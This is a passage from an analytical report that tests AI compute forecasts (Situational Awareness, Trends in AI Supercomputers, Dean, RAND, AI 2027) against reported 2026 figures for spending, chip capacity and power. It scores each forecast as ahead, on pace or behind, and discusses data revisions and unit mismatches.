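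A fitted line uses every point and is usually the best choice for a long series, but it assumes a constant growth rate. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until the middle of 2024 and about 100% a year during the switch to Blackwell chips. When the rate changes like this, giving both rates is more informative than giving one average.

Comparing only endpoints is especially unreliable for records, which rise in jumps. The trend in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* starts from 200,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025 and implies just under 500,000 at the end of February 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the largest site had about 490,000 then, almost exactly on the trend. By mid-June the record was 1.11 million, seven months ahead of the trend. Testing the forecast in February and in June would have given different results, and neither date is obviously the right one.

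### Revisions and guidance

Recent figures often change after publication. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A total of 15 million would have been almost three months behind Dean's forecast of 18 million for the end of 2025. But the January data were incomplete for the last quarter, and Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million was one to two months ahead. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* cites a figure of 17.1 million from Stanford University's AI Index, which would be about one month behind. Testing the forecast carefully would mean waiting for complete data or giving the result as a range.

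Company guidance also changes during the year, so a test of the same forecast can give different results depending on when it is done. The four companies' capex for 2026 would have been 7.8 months behind an annual doubling based on January's guidance of $640 billion, but 5.5 months behind based on October's $730 billion.

Extrapolating annual spending from part of the year can overstate or understate the lag. Fitzgerald puts spending in the first three quarters at just over $515 billion. Scaling that up to a full year gives $687 billion and a lag of 6.6 months, which is too long because spending has been rising from quarter to quarter. Multiplying the third quarter's $210 billion by four gives $840 billion and a lag of 3.1 months, which is too short because spending was lower in the first two quarters.

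Analysts' forecasts are less informative for later years. The consensus in Vanguard's chart rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. The flat line may mostly reflect analysts' reluctance to forecast growth that companies haven't yet announced, rather than a belief that growth will stop in 2028, since the consensus for 2026 rose by about half during 2026 itself. Analysts' disagreement with a doubling forecast for 2028 therefore doesn't show that the forecast has failed.

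### Do spending and computing capacity fit together?

Growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar should equal growth in the computing capacity sold. Capex has grown about 1.7-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold:

**1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5**

This matches Epoch AI's estimate that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The match is less impressive than it looks, because two factors happen to offset each other.

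The 1.49 covers 2023 to 2025, including more than a year in which performance per dollar barely rose, while the 2.5 starts in 2024. A line fitted to Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2024 and 2025 alone shows performance per dollar growing about 83% a year, which would raise the product to 3.1.

The units differ too. Epoch AI's price series multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. This gives Nvidia's GB300 credit for very fast 4-bit arithmetic, whereas H100-equivalents count only 8-bit operations. Rating the GB300 by its 8-bit speed lowers it by about a third and reduces growth in performance per dollar since 2024 from 83% to about 62%. With matching periods and units, the check becomes:

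**1.7 × 1.62 ≈ 2.75**

In Epoch AI's January data, the capacity sold each quarter grew by a factor of 2.7 a year over the same two years. Epoch AI also estimates that newly installed capacity was 2.7 times as large in 2025 as in 2024. The series are therefore consistent, and the lower figure of 2.5 includes the first half of 2026.

Part of this agreement is automatic, because Epoch AI calculates both computing capacity and performance per dollar from one database of chip sales. Multiplying its estimate of chip spending by its figure for performance per dollar would always give its total for computing capacity. The capex figures are independent evidence because they come from company accounts. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to $120 billion of chip purchases in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, an increase of 63%. The four companies' capex rose by 66% in 2025. These two rates would probably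 differ more if Epoch AI had badly misjudged the growth in chip sales.

The check is also too rough to detect small errors. Combining the low ends of the published ranges for capex and performance per dollar gives growth of 2.3-fold a year, and the high ends give 3.0-fold. Adjusting for inflation makes much less difference, raising annual growth in performance per dollar from 45% to 49%.

The remaining differences come from what capex covers. It includes buildings, so it can grow faster or slower than chip purchases. It also covers only some buyers. The largest hyperscalers' share of AI computing capacity rose in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, so their spending on chips probably grew faster than other buyers' spending.

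Timing can also separate the two. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that $600 billion would rent close to 50 GW for a year, far more than companies would switch on in 2026. He inferred that some of the money was for capacity that would open in later years. That is true of spending on land and unfinished buildings, but the comparison exaggerates the delay because it divides a purchase budget by a rental price. Epoch AI estimates that a complete data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so $600 billion buys about 16 GW.

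### Do computing capacity and power fit together?

Growth in power should equal growth in computing capacity divided by growth in performance per watt. Estimates of performance per watt are closer together than those of performance per dollar:

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to early 2025 | 34% |
| Leading AI chips over the past decade, according to the IEA | 30–40% |
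| Average chip sold, first quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024 (calculated) | 34% |
| Rate that Epoch AI uses in its own projections | 26% |

The supercomputer figure, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, includes power for cooling and other equipment as well as chips. Almost all of the gain came from better chips, since improvements to the buildings contributed less than 5% a year.

The third row comes from dividing the computing capacity in Epoch AI's sales data by the chips' rated power. The average chip sold provided 0.89 H100-equivalents per kilowatt in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.19 a year later, as buyers moved from the A100 to the H100. Over the next two quarters it rose only to 1.23. Efficiency, like performance per dollar, rises mainly when buyers move to a new generation of chips. An H100 provides about 1.4 H100-equivalents per kilowatt and a B200 about 2.1, so the next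 large rise came with the Blackwell generation.

Power depends on all the chips in service, so this check needs the 2.6-fold growth in the accumulated total, not the 2.5-fold growth in quarterly sales:

**2.6 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 1.9**

**2.6 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 2.1**

The power that AI chips need should therefore double about once a year. That agrees with the IEA's satellite data, which imply that the capacity of AI-focused sites is growing at least 2.1-fold a year. Electricity use has grown a little more slowly. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm Gartner puts consumption by AI servers at 95 TWh in 2025 and 175 TWh in 2026, an 84% increase, equivalent to doubling in just under 14 months.

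The IEA's lower figure of 50% for 2025 covers everything inside AI-focused data centres, while Gartner counts only AI servers. Gartner expects growth in the servers' electricity consumption to slow to 47% in 2027, a rate that would double consumption every 21 months.

OpenAI's figures don't provide another confirmation, because Epoch AI calculated the company's computing capacity by applying an assumed efficiency gain to its power capacity. Power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, so dividing one growth rate by the other just gives back the assumed gain of about 33% a year.

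### Scores for 2026

The table applies the lag formula to each forecast's 2026 checkpoint, using the forecast's own doubling time. "On pace" means the actual figure is within three months of the forecast, and "ahead" or "behind" means it is more than three months off in that direction. A forecast is not testable if no reported figure measures the same quantity, or if its 2026 value is only a starting point.

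Two of the comparisons need an estimate of AI spending. About $675 billion seems reasonable for 2026, made up of roughly $540 billion at the four largest companies, $70 billion at Oracle and $65 billion at CoreWeave and Nebius. This total may count some leased data centres twice, but it omits SpaceX and every Chinese company, so it is probably too low overall. BTW Media's *AI data centre capex tops $1tn despite weak returns* reports that the research firm Dell'Oro expects more than $1 trillion of data-centre capex in 2026, but that figure includes data centres that have little to do with AI.

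| Forecast | Value for 2026 | Latest figure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*: performance of the largest system | 500,000 H100-equivalents (June) | 1.11 million (June) | Ahead | 7–11 months, depending on whether the comparison uses the trend or the published value |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*: power of the largest system | 600 MW (June) | 1.1–1.3 GW (June) | Ahead | 8–14 months, after adding cooling and losses to the reported IT power |
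| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*: hardware cost of the largest system | $14 billion (June) | about $24 billion (March) | Ahead | About 10 months, but both costs are rough estimates |
| Situational Awareness: size of the largest training cluster | about 1 million H100-equivalents | 1.11 million (June) | On pace | One month ahead in June, four by late November |
| Situational Awareness: power of the largest training cluster | about 1 GW | 1.1–1.3 GW (June) | On pace | 1–3 months ahead in June |
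| Situational Awareness: world AI investment | about $500 billion | at least about $675 billion | Ahead | 5 months or more |
| Situational Awareness: world AI electricity use | about 213 TWh | 175–233 TWh | On pace | The forecast is near the middle of the range |
| Dean: world stock of AI computing capacity | 40 million H100-equivalents (end of year) | 43–45 million (September) | Ahead | Sales passed 40 million about four months early |
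| Dean: world AI data-centre power | 29 GW (end of year) | about 44–60 GW | Ahead | 7–13 months, mostly because the forecast started too low |
| Dean: world AI data-centre spending | $600 billion | at least about $675 billion | Ahead | Just over 3 months on the lower estimate |
| RAND: world AI data-centre power | about 38 GW | about 35–42 GW (mid-year) | On pace | Within two months, if the forecast refers to the middle of the year |
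| Europe 2031: world AI data-centre power | about 30 GW (start of year) | about 25–30 GW | Not testable | This is the forecast's starting value |
| EPRI and Epoch AI: US AI power capacity | about 8 GW | – | Not testable | Its starting value of 5 GW seems to cover less equipment than later estimates |
| OpenAI: its own capacity | about 4.8 GW (end of year) | – | Not testable yet | OpenAI hasn't reported its year-end capacity; outside forecasts of 5–6 GW would put it on pace |
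| Structure Research: AI-focused capacity, narrowly defined | 2.3 GW (July) | – | Not testable | This is the starting value, and no other source uses the same definition |

Several of the latest figures are calculated. The hardware cost is based on Epoch AI's estimate of $35 billion for Amazon's New Carlisle site when it had about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Hardware would typically account for a little over two-thirds of that total. The lower electricity figure is Gartner's 175 TWh, and the upper one assumes that the IEA's upper figure for AI-focused data centres in 2025 grew by another 50%. The lower figure for world power at the end of 2026 comes from Epoch AI's site database, and the higher one assumes that the 30 GW of late 2025 doubled during 2026.

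Reported growth is not behind any of the named forecasts, even though the four companies' total capex has grown more slowly than an annual doubling. Both can be true because none of the forecasts was for that total to double every year. Dean expected AI spending to double only every 18 months. Aschenbrenner forecast an annual doubling of AI investment by all buyers, and spending by other buyers has grown faster than spending by the four largest. AI has probably also taken a rising share of what the four spend.

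A reported figure can be higher than a forecast even if growth was no faster than predicted. Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 GW at the end of 2025, but Business Today gives the AI Index's estimate as 29.6 GW. He was close on the number of chips, so nearly all of the error is in the power each one needs. He assumed 0.75 kW per H100-equivalent, including the rest of the data centre, whereas Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.5 kW. His growth rate, a doubling every 12 months, looks about right. His forecast of 62 GW for 2027 is therefore probably too low, even if growth slows somewhat.

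Aschenbrenner's investment forecast has a similar problem. It starts from about $150 billion in 2024, but Epoch AI's figure of $120 billion for chip purchases that year would imply total investment of well over $200 billion, given his assumption about the share spent on chips. Some or all of reported investment's current lead over the forecast therefore existed at the start. On the conservative figure of $675 billion, investment has grown more slowly than doubling every year since 2024, so the lead could disappear in a few years.

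The scores for the largest cluster are based on counting a whole campus as one training cluster. Aschenbrenner meant a cluster for training a single model, but the owner of a campus may use much of it to serve customers or rent it to other companies. Counting only the chips used to train one model would make his forecast untestable, because companies rarely disclose that number.

The table also relies on very little independent data. Most of the latest figures depend on Epoch AI's estimates, with the capex figures and Gartner's electricity estimate the main exceptions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had four authors, three of whom were affiliated with Epoch AI. An error in Epoch AI's chip prices would move several scores in the same direction.

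### How forecasters have graded themselves

The most detailed self-assessment is the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It scores each numerical prediction by its pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. Computing capacity grew mostly on pace, which agrees with the scores above. The possible exception was the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no company had clearly surpassed the run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it was very unsure because companies disclose so little.

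Pace and lag are two ways of expressing the same measurement. Four-company capex will have doubled 1.54 times between 2024 and 2026, which is 77% of the two doublings expected at an annual pace. The 23% shortfall, multiplied by 24 months, gives the same lag of 5.5 months.

The headline figure of 65% depends on how the group combined its results. It averaged them by category first, which gave between 58% and 66%. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing capacity, so computing capacity gets nearly half the weight in the simple average. The group prefers to average by category because it mainly wants to predict what AI will be able to do, and it considers computing capacity a less direct guide to that. The overall score from either method is the wrong one to quote for chips and data centres.

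The result can also depend on which version of a forecast is tested. The AI Futures Project reported that the length of coding tasks AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of its model's central path, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph it had published, which contained an error. Analysts should save a copy of a forecast on the day it is published, because a later correction may improve the forecast but also changes what is being tested.

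Most objections in the comments were about predictions other than those for chips and power. One reader argued that the group had too little data to grade the prediction of how much AI speeds up software research, and suspected that it had underestimated the effect. That prediction was among the furthest behind pace, so a higher estimate would raise the overall score without changing the result for computing capacity.

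Stock Alarm, an investment site, marked Aschenbrenner's prediction of a 1 GW cluster by 2026 as a hit, citing sites that were "announced or operational" in early 2026. This was premature, because Epoch AI estimates that no site reached 1 GW until March and that the largest had less than half of the predicted million H100-equivalents at the start of the year. Colossus 2 passed a million in June, which made the grade correct, but only because that one site opened close to its expected date. Several others that companies had announced for 2026 did not open close to theirs.
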